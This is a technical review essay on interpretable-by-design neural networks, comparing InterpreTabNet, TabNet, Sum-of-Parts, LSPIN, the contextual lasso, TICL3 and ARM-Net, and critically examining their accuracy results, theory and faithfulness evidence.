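InterpreTabNet does better than TabNet on four datasets and worse on three. On the mushroom dataset, it reaches 96.62%, below the 98.5% that a model can reach from odour alone. When one feature provides most of the predictive information, we would expect every step to use it, but a reward for differing masks discourages this. Si and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that forced diversity might bring in features that do not help, and respond that InterpreTabNet produces clear masks with two steps. Clear masks do not really settle the matter, because a clear mask can still select a feature that the prediction does not need.

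The evidence that InterpreTabNet is more interpretable comes mostly from a survey. Si and colleagues showed 20 master's and PhD students with a background in machine learning pictures of the explanations from five unnamed models, and asked which was best for determining the important features. Thirteen chose InterpreTabNet and three chose TabNet. In another survey, the students compared GPT-4's descriptions of the two models' masks, and 12 of the 20 preferred the ones based on InterpreTabNet. If the students had chosen at random, at least 12 would have preferred InterpreTabNet about a quarter of the time. The vote on the pictures is more convincing, but it measures the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

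Si and colleagues also report that InterpreTabNet outperformed existing methods on four of the six synthetic datasets. They present this as a test of faithfulness, but it is closer to a test of whether the model has learned the data. On a synthetic dataset with four relevant features, most of InterpreTabNet's masks highlighted those four, while TabNet gave them lower weights. This comparison of masks is more direct evidence about feature selection, but it still isn't evidence about faithfulness.

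### TabNet's accuracy over time

Accuracy was a large part of TabNet's initial appeal. Arık and Pfister reported 96.99% accuracy on forest cover, compared with 89.34% for XGBoost. At classifying poker hands, a task that hand-written rules solve perfectly, TabNet reached 99.2% and XGBoost 71.1%. On four datasets about customers and incomes, TabNet matched the best tree ensembles or trailed them by up to 0.3 points.

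TabNet does less well in the later comparison by Si and colleagues. XGBoost beats it on four of their seven datasets, and its lead on forest cover shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.9, though it keeps its large lead on poker hands. The Higgs boson result, where the task is to separate particle collisions into two classes, deserves little weight. TabNet scored 52.94% after training on 500,000 examples, but Arık and Pfister had reached 66.66% with 10,000 and 72.92% with 100,000, so it looks as if something went wrong in the later training runs. Neither comparison includes the tabular models of 2025 and 2026, and TabNet's early wins don't give us reason to expect it to match them.

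## Sum-of-Parts: a weighted sum over groups of features

Sum-of-Parts adds feature selection to an already trained network, whereas TabNet builds it into the network itself. For each input, Sum-of-Parts selects up to 20 groups of features, runs the network on each group separately and outputs a weighted sum of the results. The groups and their weights are the explanation. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on images and text, where a single patch or word rarely means much.

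### Self-attributing neural networks

Sum-of-Parts is a self-attributing neural network. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of terms, and each term depends on a known subset of the features. With m terms,

f(x) = θ(x)_1 · h(x_G1) + … + θ(x)_m · h(x_Gm)

Here G_i is a feature group, x_Gi holds the values of its features, h turns those values into a number and θ(x)_i is the group's weight. The product θ(x)_i · h(x_Gi) is the group's contribution. The contributions always add up to the output, so every network of this kind satisfies additivity. Although h receives only the values of the group's features, the weight can depend on the whole input.

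The formula comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). They started from linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, and let a neural network choose new coefficients for every input. The coefficients could multiply any quantity that people can interpret, such as the similarity between the input and a stored example. Sum-of-Parts narrows these quantities to subsets of the input features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts networks with built-in explanations into five families, based on attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes and rules. Sum-of-Parts fits the attribution-based family.

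Several older models are special cases of this weighted sum. A neural additive model has one small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so every group is a single feature and every weight is fixed at 1. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Additive Models* that a graph of each small network's output against its feature is an exact description of the whole model. However, the model cannot represent interactions between features. On California house prices, its typical error was 0.562, compared with 0.492 for an unrestricted network. On a dataset for predicting deaths in intensive care, the two scored almost the same (0.830 and 0.832, where higher is better), so leaving out interactions does not always make predictions much worse.

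BagNet, an image classifier, uses fixed square patches as its groups and ignores their positions in the image. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports that with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct label was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6% of images. FRESH, a 2020 method for text, has only one group. It keeps the 20% of words that receive the most attention from one language model and trains a second model to predict from those words alone.

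TabNet also nearly meets the definition, since its output is a sum over steps. But its mask entries can be fractions that depend on the whole row, so a step can receive more information than the values of the features it keeps.

### Why single features fall short

You and colleagues argue that self-attributing networks have performed poorly because their groups were too small, too rigid or too few. Their theory compares a network's contributions with a target function f*, which is the function the network should learn. It starts from an input of all zeros, inserts the true values of some subset S of the features, and records how much f* changes. The contributions of the groups that lie entirely inside S should add up to that change. The insertion error is the difference:

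|f*(x_S) − f*(0) − Σ α_i|, summing over the groups G_i inside S

In this formula, x_S is the input x with all features outside S set to zero, and α_i is the contribution of group i to the prediction for the full input x. The total insertion error is the sum of this error over all subsets S.

Take f*(x) = x1·x2 and the input (1, 1). Inserting either feature alone leaves the product at 0, and inserting both raises it to 1. A single-feature model has two contributions, α1 and α2, so its total insertion error is

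|α1| + |α2| + |1 − α1 − α2|

The three quantities inside the absolute value bars sum to 1, so their absolute values add up to at least 1. A model with one group, {1, 2}, and a contribution of 1 has no error, because the group contributes nothing when only one of its features is present.

| Contributions | Error for {1} | Error for {2} | Error for {1, 2} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α1 = 0, α2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
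| α1 = 0.5, α2 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| α1 = 1, α2 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| α1 = 1, α2 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One group {1, 2} with 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row contains the Shapley values, which split the credit equally between the two features. No other pair of numbers does better, but the first row, which gives neither feature any credit, does equally well.

For a single product, the smallest possible total error is at most 1 however many features it has, because contributions of zero are wrong only for the full set. The Sum-of-Parts paper therefore uses a sum of two overlapping products, such as x1·x2 + x2·x3. At (1, 1, 1), the smallest total error with three separate contributions is 2, reached for example by giving x2 a contribution of 1 and the others zero. Giving the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} a contribution of 1 each leaves no error.

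The theorem for this family of functions gives a lower bound on the total insertion error of any single-feature model. A solver can compute this bound for a given number of features. A second theorem shows that m groups are enough for zero error on any polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of features. Each group holds the features in one of these sets, and its contribution is the sum of the terms that involve exactly those features.

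Single contributions fail on the products because the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. You and colleagues describe the products as data with "correlated features", which is misleading because the features need not be correlated. In Syn1, the synthetic dataset whose label depends on X1·X2, the two features are statistically independent, and single contributions fail there for the same reason.

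### How fast the error grows

You et al. state in the main text that the errors of single-feature models grow exponentially with the number of features. They base this on exponential curves fitted to bounds they computed with a solver for up to 20 features, and in the appendix they call the general pattern a conjecture.

The curves also describe totals over all subsets of features. With d features there are 2^d subsets, or about e^(0.693d). The fitted insertion error for two overlapping products grows more slowly, at about e^(0.198d), so the average error per subset falls as features are added.

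For example, suppose there are 18 features and each product uses 12 of them, with six in common. A model that sets every contribution to zero has a total insertion error of 128, summed over 262,144 subsets. Almost every subset lacks at least one feature from each product, so the function is zero there and the model is correct. The total is large because there are so many subsets, and it is a poor guide to the error on a typical one.

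The deletion error, a counterpart measure that removes features from the full input, supports the theory more strongly. For a single product of 20 features, the fitted total error is about 185,000 over roughly a million subsets, or 0.18 per subset. This average also falls as the number of features grows, but much more slowly.

### Why the bound does not limit accuracy

The insertion error measures how well one fixed set of contributions predicts the effect of adding features. A model can have a large insertion error and still give the right output for every full input, because its weights can change with the input. The Sum-of-Parts paper nevertheless presents the bound as the reason single-feature models perform badly.

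The product x1·x2 shows this. Suppose the first term is h(x1) = x1 with weight θ(x)_1 = x2, and the second term has weight zero. The model's output is x2·x1, which is correct for every input, and each h receives a single feature. At (1, 1), the contributions are 1 and 0, so the total insertion error is still 1. The explanation attributes the whole output to x1, even though x2 matters just as much through the weight.

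Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already warned that if nothing restricts θ(x), the model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable. They add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the weights and the gradient of the output. This makes the weights vary slowly, so that the model behaves like a linear one around each input. In the example, the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1) and the weights are (1, 0), so the penalty would increase the loss for this solution. The training loss of Sum-of-Parts has no such term.

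Interactions do limit the accuracy of a neural additive model, but this follows from its fixed weights, not from the insertion-error theorem. For example, when x1 and x2 can each be 0 or 1, no sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2 equals x1·x2 on all four inputs. The best such sum is wrong by 0.25 on at least one of them. This limit may explain part of the gap on house prices.

The theory is still a good argument for explaining predictions with groups of features. If two features matter only together, a score for the pair describes their effect better than two separate scores can.

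### How Sum-of-Parts computes a prediction

The method needs a backbone, which is the existing trained network. For photographs, You and colleagues use a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches. Each patch counts as one feature. The prediction then takes five steps:

1. A copy of the backbone reads the complete image and produces a vector for each patch. Training adjusts this copy and leaves the original alone.
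2. The group generator applies self-attention to these vectors. It compares each patch with all the others and gives them attention weights that sum to one. Every patch thus proposes one candidate group, and the model keeps 20 of the 196 candidates, evenly spaced.
3. In each of these groups, the 20% of patches with the highest attention weights get a 1 in the mask, and the rest get a 0. That leaves about 39 patches per group. A patch can belong to several groups.
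4. The frozen backbone runs once on each masked image. It produces a logit for each class, which is the raw score that a classifier turns into a probability, and a vector that encodes the group.
5. The group selector compares the encodings with a vector that represents the class. It passes the resulting scores through sparsemax, which gives some groups a weight of exactly zero, and the model adds up the weighted logits.

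For one class, the result is

f(x) = c_1·y_1 + … + c_m·y_m

where y_i is the backbone's logit for group i and c_i is the group's weight. For example, suppose sparsemax gives three groups weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If their logits are 8, 4 and 9, the output is 0.65 × 8 + 0.35 × 4 = 6.6. The third group has the highest logit but doesn't count.

Each class has its own group weights. The class vector is initialized to the backbone's weights for that class, so the same group can have a large weight for "beagle" and zero weight for "castle".

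Sum-of-Parts uses binary masks because a small nonzero entry would let information about a supposedly removed patch reach the backbone. The masks limit only the backbone's input, though, because the generator that produces them, like other selectors, processes the whole input.

Because sparsemax weights sum to one, the output of Sum-of-Parts is a weighted average of the groups' logits. The zero-error theorem behind the method instead lets the groups' contributions add up freely. For example, a backbone that computes x1·x2 + x2·x3 perfectly returns 1 for each of the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} at (1, 1, 1). Any weighted average is then 1, but the correct output is 2. This may matter little in classification, where only the order of the classes' logits determines the prediction, but it is a bigger concern when the model has to predict a quantity.

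Sum-of-Parts also limits each group to 20% of the patches, whereas a group in the theorem can be as large as the interaction requires. An interaction among a third of the patches therefore cannot fit in a single Sum-of-Parts group.

### Training with binary masks

Binary masks block gradients, a problem that L2X avoids with relaxed sampling and INVASE with rewards. Sum-of-Parts instead multiplies each group's logit by an extra number during training:

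λ_i = (attention on the selected features) − (attention on the other features)

This number has a gradient even though the mask doesn't. Suppose there are five features with attention weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The top 20% is the first feature alone, so λ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If a higher logit from this group would reduce the loss, training increases λ by moving attention towards the first feature. If a higher logit would increase the loss, training moves attention to the other four, and one of them may eventually replace the first feature in the top 20%.

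This signal is rather crude. It shows whether the current group is useful, but not which unselected features would be better, because the backbone has not run on them as part of this group. When λ falls, the unselected feature with the most attention gains the most, whether or not it is useful.

Another possible problem is that λ is negative whenever the selected features hold less than half of the attention. If attention is spread evenly over many patches, λ is about −0.6. When λ is negative, the loss treats a high logit as a low one, which could train the group selector to prefer the wrong groups. A temperature setting controls how concentrated the attention is, and presumably keeps λ from being negative often.

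For tasks that predict a quantity, λ scales the error of each group instead of its output. One formula in the appendix also includes λ in the final prediction, but the main algorithm leaves it out. If λ is included, a group's weight is λ_i·c_i, not c_i alone.

### Accuracy

You et al. tested the method on three datasets. ImageNet-S contains photographs with outlines of the objects, and they used one image for each of its 919 classes. CosmoGrid contains simulated maps of the matter in the universe, from which a model predicts two physical quantities. In MultiRC, the model reads a passage, a question and a possible answer, and predicts whether the answer is correct.

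Most of the competing methods are adapted from explanation methods that score features after training. RISE, for example, hides random parts of the input and records the effect on the output. The adapted versions, whose names end in "-F", keep the 20% of features with the highest scores as a single group, and the backbone predicts from that group alone.

| | ImageNet-S error (%) | CosmoGrid squared error | MultiRC error (%) |
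|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone with all features | 9.7 | 0.009 | 31.8 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7 | 0.025 | 36.6 |
| SHAP-F | 30.6 | 0.028 | 45.5 |
| LIME-F | 32.7 | 0.049 | 47.5 |
| RISE-F | 73.2 | 0.036 | 36.6 |
| BagNet | 50.1 | – | – |
| FRESH, without retraining | 53.7 | – | 38.6 |

Sum-of-Parts has the lowest error of the self-attributing models on the first two tasks and ties with RISE-F on the third. However, its error is almost three times the backbone's on both ImageNet-S and CosmoGrid. A hospital or a court would have to value the explanation very highly to accept that increase, while the loss of about five points on MultiRC is easier to justify.

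Some of this loss probably comes from running a frozen network on images with four fifths of their patches missing. You and colleagues cite evidence that vision transformers handle missing patches fairly well, but the backbone was trained on complete images. FRESH normally avoids this problem by training its second model on the selected words. In this comparison, You and colleagues instead feed FRESH's selection straight into the frozen backbone. This restricts both methods in the same way but removes half of FRESH's design, so the 53.7% shouldn't count as FRESH's real performance on images.

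Sum-of-Parts leads SHAP-F by 3.9 percentage points, or about 36 of the 919 images. The reported margins are ±1.7 points for Sum-of-Parts and ±2.7 for SHAP-F, so the ranges overlap slightly. The ranges also overlap on CosmoGrid.

Sum-of-Parts can use much more of the image than SHAP-F, an advantage the table does not show. SHAP-F makes its prediction from 20% of the patches, while Sum-of-Parts uses 20% in each of its groups. You et al. tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 groups on ImageNet-S and found that accuracy improved up to five groups and then levelled off. The error was 6 points higher with two groups than with five. If the error with five groups is close to the 26.7% in the table, the error with two is about 33%, which is worse than SHAP-F. The lead therefore seems to depend on having more than two groups. This fits the theory, which favours multiple groups, but also the simpler explanation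 that a model is more accurate when it uses more of the image.

The small computing budget also limits the competing methods. SHAP-F, LIME-F and RISE-F each had 20 runs of the backbone to score 196 patches, so they had fewer measurements than scores to estimate. More runs would probably improve them. The comparison is fair for someone who can run the backbone only 20 times, but it doesn't show how good a single group can be.

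You et al. also changed the size of the groups after training. On ImageNet-S, Sum-of-Parts's error rose more slowly than the other models' as the groups shrank below 20%. On MultiRC, FRESH was slightly better at group sizes that Sum-of-Parts had not been trained on. A user who wants shorter explanations can therefore shrink the groups without retraining, but will lose some accuracy.

### Overlap with annotated objects

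You and colleagues compare the groups with the hand-drawn object outlines in ImageNet-S. They use intersection over union, which divides the area a group shares with the object by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. For MultiRC, they compare the groups with the words that human annotators marked as the reason for the answer. CosmoGrid has no annotations, so they use pixel brightness to calculate a "purity" score, which measures how well a group matches structures that cosmologists recognise.

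| | ImageNet-S overlap | CosmoGrid purity | MultiRC overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.630 | 0.647 | 0.176 |
| FullGrad-F | 0.511 | 0.529 | 0.107 |
| FRESH, without retraining | 0.464 | – | 0.176 |
| SHAP-F | 0.391 | 0.397 | 0.135 |
| LIME-F | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.177 |

On both image tasks, Sum-of-Parts is clearly ahead of FullGrad, which scores features by their gradients and comes second. Sum-of-Parts was given no information about where the objects were. On text, three methods are level, and all three match the annotators poorly.

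The average image score of 0.63 is puzzlingly high. If an object fills half the picture and a group covers 20%, the overlap can't exceed 0.4 even when the whole group lies on the object. An average of 0.63 is possible only if most objects are about as large as a group or the score combines several groups, and the Sum-of-Parts paper gives no rule for combining them. Its appendix also defines the score as one minus the overlap, which would reverse the ranking. This is presumably a mistake, because the results table treats higher scores as better.

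On ImageNet and MultiRC, You and colleagues apply a blur that makes the groups more contiguous. This helps the groups match objects, which are usually connected regions too. They don't mention a similar blur for the other methods, so some of the difference between methods may come from the blur.

A high overlap with the object makes an explanation plausible, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a model that relies on the background should have groups in the background. You et al. look for such cases by comparing correct and incorrect predictions. Objects made up 64.9% of the groups when Sum-of-Parts was right and 57.3% when it was wrong, and the other methods showed a similar pattern. They suggest that relying on objects instead of misleading backgrounds helps the model predict correctly. Another possible explanation is that large, clear objects are easier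 to classify and also easier for a group to cover.

### Computing cost

With 20 groups, Sum-of-Parts runs the backbone 20 times for each input, while FRESH and BagNet need one run. The group generator also contains a copy of the backbone, which adds most of another run. You and colleagues don't seem to include this in their count.

Sparse group weights make the explanation shorter but do not save any computation, because the backbone must encode every group before the selector can give some of them a weight of zero. Using fewer groups would save time. Five groups would cut the computation to about a quarter, with little loss of accuracy on ImageNet-S.

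Training is less demanding because the backbone stays frozen. One pass through ImageNet took up to a day on the researchers' hardware, and the model converged after half a pass.

### Changes since 2023

The first version of the method, described by You, Qu and colleagues (2023) in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, used sparsemax to make the feature masks as well as the group weights, so a mask entry could be any number from zero to one.

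| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mask entries | From 0 to 1 | Only 0 or 1 |
| Features in a group | About 60% | 20% |
| Candidate groups for an image | 392 | 196 |
| Groups the backbone processes | All the candidates | At most 20 |
| ImageNet classes in the test | 10 | 919 |
| Accuracy (backbone) | 88.8% (91.6%) | 73.3% (90.3%) |
| Exponential growth of the error | Theorem, proven up to 20 features | Conjecture |

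The older masks had the same weakness as TabNet's fractional ones. They also kept more than half of the image in a typical group. A group that large is a weak explanation, even if the model uses exactly the features in it.

The 2023 version of Sum-of-Parts lost much less accuracy than the 2025 version, which lost 17 points. It scored 2.8 points below its backbone on ten ImageNet classes and 2.5 points below on PASCAL VOC 07, another set of photographs, where it tied with FRESH. The 2025 test has far more classes, and each group gives the backbone far less of the image, so it is unclear how much of the extra loss is due to the stricter masks.

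## Sparse linear rules and interactions chosen for each input

TabNet's masks and the groups in Sum-of-Parts show which features enter a computation, but not what the network does with them. If a mask keeps age and blood pressure, a higher age could raise the predicted risk, lower it, or matter only when blood pressure is high. Choosing a sparse linear rule for each input removes part of this uncertainty. The rule multiplies each feature value by a coefficient, often zero, and adds up the products. Each product is that feature's contribution, and its sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output.

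### LSPIN and LLSPIN: a gate for each feature

Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, wanted neural networks that work on medical tables with thousands of columns and few patients. Their model, LSPIN, has a gating network (the selector) and a prediction network. The gating network reads the whole input and computes a number μ_d between −1 and 1 for each feature d, which sets a gate:

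z_d = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ_d + ε_d))

The prediction network then receives z_d · x_d instead of x_d. The random noise ε_d has a standard deviation of 0.5 during training and is set to zero afterwards. A gate with μ_d = −0.8 is closed after training, but the noise opens it about 27% of the time during training, so the network can still learn that the feature is useful. When sparsemax gives a feature zero weight on an input, the network can't learn from that input that the feature is useful.

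LSPIN's training loss includes a differentiable penalty on the expected number of open gates, so LSPIN doesn't need the rewards that INVASE uses. The gates also don't have to sum to one. In Yang and colleagues' synthetic tests, at most about 3.5% of the gates ended up between zero and one.

In LLSPIN, the linear form of the model, the prediction network is a single weighted sum:

prediction = b + w_1·z_1·x_1 + … + w_D·z_D·x_D

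The gates depend on the input, but the weights w do not. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of samples that follow different rules:

- Group 1: y = −2·x1 + x2 − 0.5·x3
- Group 2: y = −0.5·x3 + x4 − 2·x5

The weights (−2, 1, −0.5, 1, −2) fit both groups if the gates are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) in group 1 and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) in group 2. LLSPIN found the right features from ten training samples. For a group 1 input with x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and x3 = 1, the features contribute −2, 2 and −0.5, so the prediction is −0.5. The first two contributions cancel out, which a mask would not show.

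Because a gate is never negative, it can shrink a coefficient or remove it but cannot change its sign. When Yang and colleagues changed the coefficient of x3 to +0.5 in group 2 only, they had to switch to the nonlinear LSPIN, which selected the right features and predicted well but has no coefficients.

Surprisingly, the linear version was more accurate than LSPIN on all six real biomedical and text datasets, perhaps because a linear rule overfits less when there are few samples. On TOX-171, which has 5,748 features, it reached 92.6% accuracy with a median of six features per input. The lasso, a standard linear method that selects the same features for every input, reached 87.7% with 49 features. However, the gating network still needs all 5,748 features as input to choose those few.

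### The contextual lasso: separate features for choosing the rule

Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, argue that a linear rule is hard to interpret when its coefficients depend on the same features that they multiply. They divide the features into explanatory features x and contextual features z:

prediction = x_1·β_1(z) + … + x_p·β_p(z)

The formula omits the intercept. A neural network computes the coefficients β from z alone. In a model of house prices in Beijing, for example, z is the location and x includes the floor and whether the building has an elevator. The coefficient for the elevator is zero throughout the inner city, where older buildings usually lack elevators. A higher floor lowers the price there but mostly makes no difference further out.

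To make the coefficients sparse, training limits the sum of their absolute values, averaged over all training inputs, to a constant λ. A "projection layer" enforces this limit by moving every raw coefficient towards zero by the same amount τ, and setting it to zero if its absolute value is less than τ. Suppose λ = 1.5 and the only two training inputs have raw coefficients (3, −1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, −0.3). Then τ is 0.5, and the final coefficients are (2.5, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0). As the second input shows, all of an input's coefficients can be zero, whereas sparsemax always gives at least one feature a positive weight.

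This happened often when Thompson and colleagues predicted the energy use of a Belgian home from 25 sensor and weather readings, with the time and date as context. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the median share of nonzero coefficients was 0%, so at least half of those predictions used no readings. In the results below, a relative loss of 1 means the model did no better than a constant prediction.

| | Relative loss | Average readings used |
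|---|---|---|
| Contextual lasso | 0.356 | 2.8 |
| Deep neural network | 0.433 | 25.0 |
| LLSPIN | 0.639 | 24.5 |
| Lasso | 0.690 | 11.6 |

A zero is also stronger evidence here than in LLSPIN or TabNet. The network that chooses the coefficients does not take the explanatory features as input, so a feature with a coefficient of zero has no influence on the prediction as long as the context stays the same. However, the contributions do not explain the effect of the context. Someone also has to decide which features belong in the context, and Thompson and colleagues say there are no definitive rules for this. On Syn4, the synthetic dataset where X11 determines which formula applies, an analyst would need to know beforehand to put X11 in the context.

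Thompson and colleagues got their most impressive result in predicting the progression of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, with age and sex as context. A version of their network for grouped features had a relative loss of 0.113, against 0.263 for the next best method. But the 5,875 recordings came from only 42 patients, and the researchers seem to have split the recordings at random, so the same patients would appear in the training and test sets. Age and sex nearly identify a person in a group that small, so the network may have partly learned how ill each patient was. A test on new patients would be more convincing.

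### TICL3: a shared rule with a local correction

LLSPIN and the contextual lasso train a new network for each dataset. TICL3, which Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, introduced in October 2026, instead relies on TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. Such a model has learned from many other tables, and can make predictions for a new table after reading its labelled rows, without further training. TICL3 uses it as follows:

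1. TabICLv2 computes class probabilities for every training row, along with a vector called a representation. It doesn't see that row's own label.
2. A sparse linear model learns to reproduce these probabilities from the features. All inputs share its coefficients P.
3. For a new input, TICL3 finds the 400 training rows with the most similar representations and gives the closest ones the most weight.
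4. A second sparse linear model, with coefficients D\*, learns the errors that the shared model makes on those rows.
5. TICL3 adds the two models together.

For each class, this gives

W\* = P + D\*

score = b\* + W\*_1·x_1 + … + W\*_D·x_D

contribution of feature j = (x_j − average of x_j) · W\*_j

where b\* is the sum of the two models' intercepts. The contributions add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, which is the score that the same rule would give to an input with average features. TICL3 then limits the scores to the range from 0 to 1 and rescales them to sum to one.

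Here is a made-up example for one of two classes, with features rescaled to have an average of zero:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Shared coefficient (P) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Local correction (D\*) | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Combined coefficient (W\*) | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Contribution | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a baseline of 0.40, the score is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.78. Feature 2 affects the score only through the local correction. A feature drops out of the combined rule only if both coefficients are zero or happen to cancel, so the correction can add features more easily than it can remove them.

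TICL3 is nearly as accurate as TabICLv2, trailing it by an average of 1.1 percentage points over 386 evaluations on classification benchmarks. It beat CatBoost, a strong ensemble of decision trees, in 266 of those evaluations. Eisenberg and colleagues capped the training sets at 1,600 rows, so these results may not carry over to large tables.

The evidence that it finds the right features is weaker. Eisenberg and colleagues used versions of Syn4 to Syn6 and a fourth task with 50 features, and told each method how many features to pick. They measured the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the false discovery rate, with 1 being perfect. TICL3 scored 0.51 on the version of Syn4, where random choices would score about 0.36. Its average of 0.54 over the four tasks was the highest among the models with built-in explanations. However, LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods, all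 applied to TabICLv2, scored higher on every task. Eisenberg and colleagues include them only for reference, because the scores these methods give features do not determine any prediction. This matters for faithfulness, but a researcher who mainly wants to know which features generated the data might do better with LIME.

Eisenberg and colleagues state that the contributions do not show how the features influenced the representation, the choice of neighbours or the fitted coefficients, so a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction. On Syn4, X11 may get a small coefficient because all the neighbours have values of X11 on the same side of zero, even though X11 is the reason they are neighbours. In the example, raising feature 1 by 1 would add 0.15 to the score under the current rule, but it could also change the neighbours and therefore the rule.

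A faster variant of TICL3 fits up to 64 linear models in advance and blends the eight whose representations are most similar to the new input's. On the synthetic tasks, its explanation was blank for 73.3% of inputs because all the contributions were zero. Its predictions for those inputs depended entirely on which models it blended, yet its overall accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.6% for the main version.

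### Interactions

Each of these rules is additive for a single input, but the coefficients change from one input to another. An interaction is an effect of two or more features that is not the sum of their separate effects. For example, floor and location interact if a higher floor lowers the price of a flat in central Beijing but doesn't affect the price in the suburbs.

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a formal definition from 2017. The features in a set I interact in a function f if it is impossible to write

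f(x) = the sum, over every i in I, of a function f_i that does not depend on x_i

For two features, this means that f cannot be written as the sum of one part that does not depend on x1 and another that does not depend on x2. The features interact in x1·x2 but not in x1² + x2². With three features, x1·x2 + x2·x3 contains two interacting pairs but no three-way interaction, because the first product does not depend on x3 and the second does not depend on x1.

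### ARM-Net: choosing cross-features for each input

A linear rule hides interactions in the process that chooses its coefficients. Cai, Jagadish and colleagues (2021), in *ARM-Net*, put them in the explanation instead. ARM-Net builds "cross-features", each of which multiplies several transformed features together:

c_i = exp(w_i1·e_1 + … + w_im·e_m) = exp(e_1)^w_i1 × … × exp(e_m)^w_im

Here e_j is a learned vector that encodes feature j, and the formula applies to each of its entries separately. Suppose e_1 and e_2 are single numbers, each with a weight of 1. Raising e_1 from 0 to 0.7 roughly doubles the cross-feature, from 1 to 2 if e_2 is 0, but from 2 to 4 if e_2 is 0.7. The increase depends on e_2, so the two features interact in c_i.

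Each weight w_ij is a number that stays fixed after training, multiplied by a number from sparse attention. The attention step scores the features of the current input and passes the scores through a generalised form of sparsemax. A feature with a weight of zero contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect on the cross-feature. The same cross-feature can therefore combine weekday and location for one input and other features for the next.

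These products show less than Cai and colleagues claim when they present them as the interactions behind each prediction. The best models computed 16 to 256 cross-features per input and fed all of them to an ordinary neural network. That network can combine features from different cross-features into interactions that no single product contains. It can also approximate a logarithm, which turns the product of exp(e_1) and exp(e_2) back into the sum e_1 + e_2. A more accurate version, ARM-Net+, adds the output of a second network that does not use the cross-features.

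On a dataset of hospital readmissions of patients with diabetes, three of the eight most common "interaction terms" contained only one feature, so they are not interactions. Cai and colleagues reasonably conclude that complex interactions may be unnecessary on some datasets.

ARM-Net predicted better than AFN on all five datasets, with AUC gains of 0.0007 to 0.0195. AFN is an earlier model that uses the same cross-features for every input. The gains can't be attributed to per-input selection alone, because AFN also accepts only positive inputs and uses logarithms where ARM-Net uses exponentials.

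### Interaction terms that are the same for every input

The main alternative is a generalised additive model with interactions:

g(expected y) = β + f_1(x_1) + … + f_p(x_p) + the sum of f_I(x_I) over a fixed list of feature sets I

The function g sets the scale on which the terms add up, such as the log-odds for a yes-or-no label (the logarithm of the odds that y = 1). The neural additive models from the previous section have the same form without the interaction terms. A reader can plot a two-feature term as a map and see its effect for all inputs at once.

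The difficulty is choosing which interactions to include. TabDistill, a method by Jia and colleagues, fits a tabular foundation model, then hides many combinations of features to look for the interactions that affect its output on each training row. It counts how often each interaction appears and puts the most frequent ones in the additive model. On 79 small datasets, the interactions it chose gave better predictions on average than those chosen by FAST, a standard method that considers only pairs. Counting can miss an interaction that matters a great deal for a few unusual inputs.

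A fixed list of terms can still represent a switch, where one feature determines which others matter. The log-odds in Syn4 equal a function of X11 plus a three-way interaction of X1, X2 and X11 and four pair terms, which match X11 with each of X3 to X6. When X11 is negative, the pair terms are zero, and otherwise the three-way term is zero. X11 appears in every term, so a reader cannot overlook it. A per-input model gives shorter explanations, which seem most useful when a full list would be too long to read.

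### Features selected together may not interact

Features that share a TabNet step can interact because the same network layers process them. Features in the same Sum-of-Parts group can likewise interact inside the backbone. In both models, though, features processed together don't have to interact, because the network can just add their separate effects.

Syn1 and Syn2 show the difference. In Syn1 the log-odds that Y = 1 are −X1·X2, and in Syn2 they are 4 − X3² − X4² − X5² − X6². Setting each of two features to 0 or 1 and comparing the four results checks whether they interact. The Syn2 results in the table use X5 = 2 and X6 = 0.

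| Log-odds | Syn1: X1 and X2 | Syn2: X3 and X4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first is 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the second is 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Joint change minus the two separate changes | −1 | 0 |

In Syn1, X1 and X2 have an effect only together, whereas in Syn2 the effects of X3 and X4 add up exactly. A perfect selector would choose X1 and X2 for Syn1 and X3 to X6 for Syn2, but its selections would not show which features are multiplied and which are added. Arık and Pfister's Syn2 masks are therefore not evidence of a four-way interaction.

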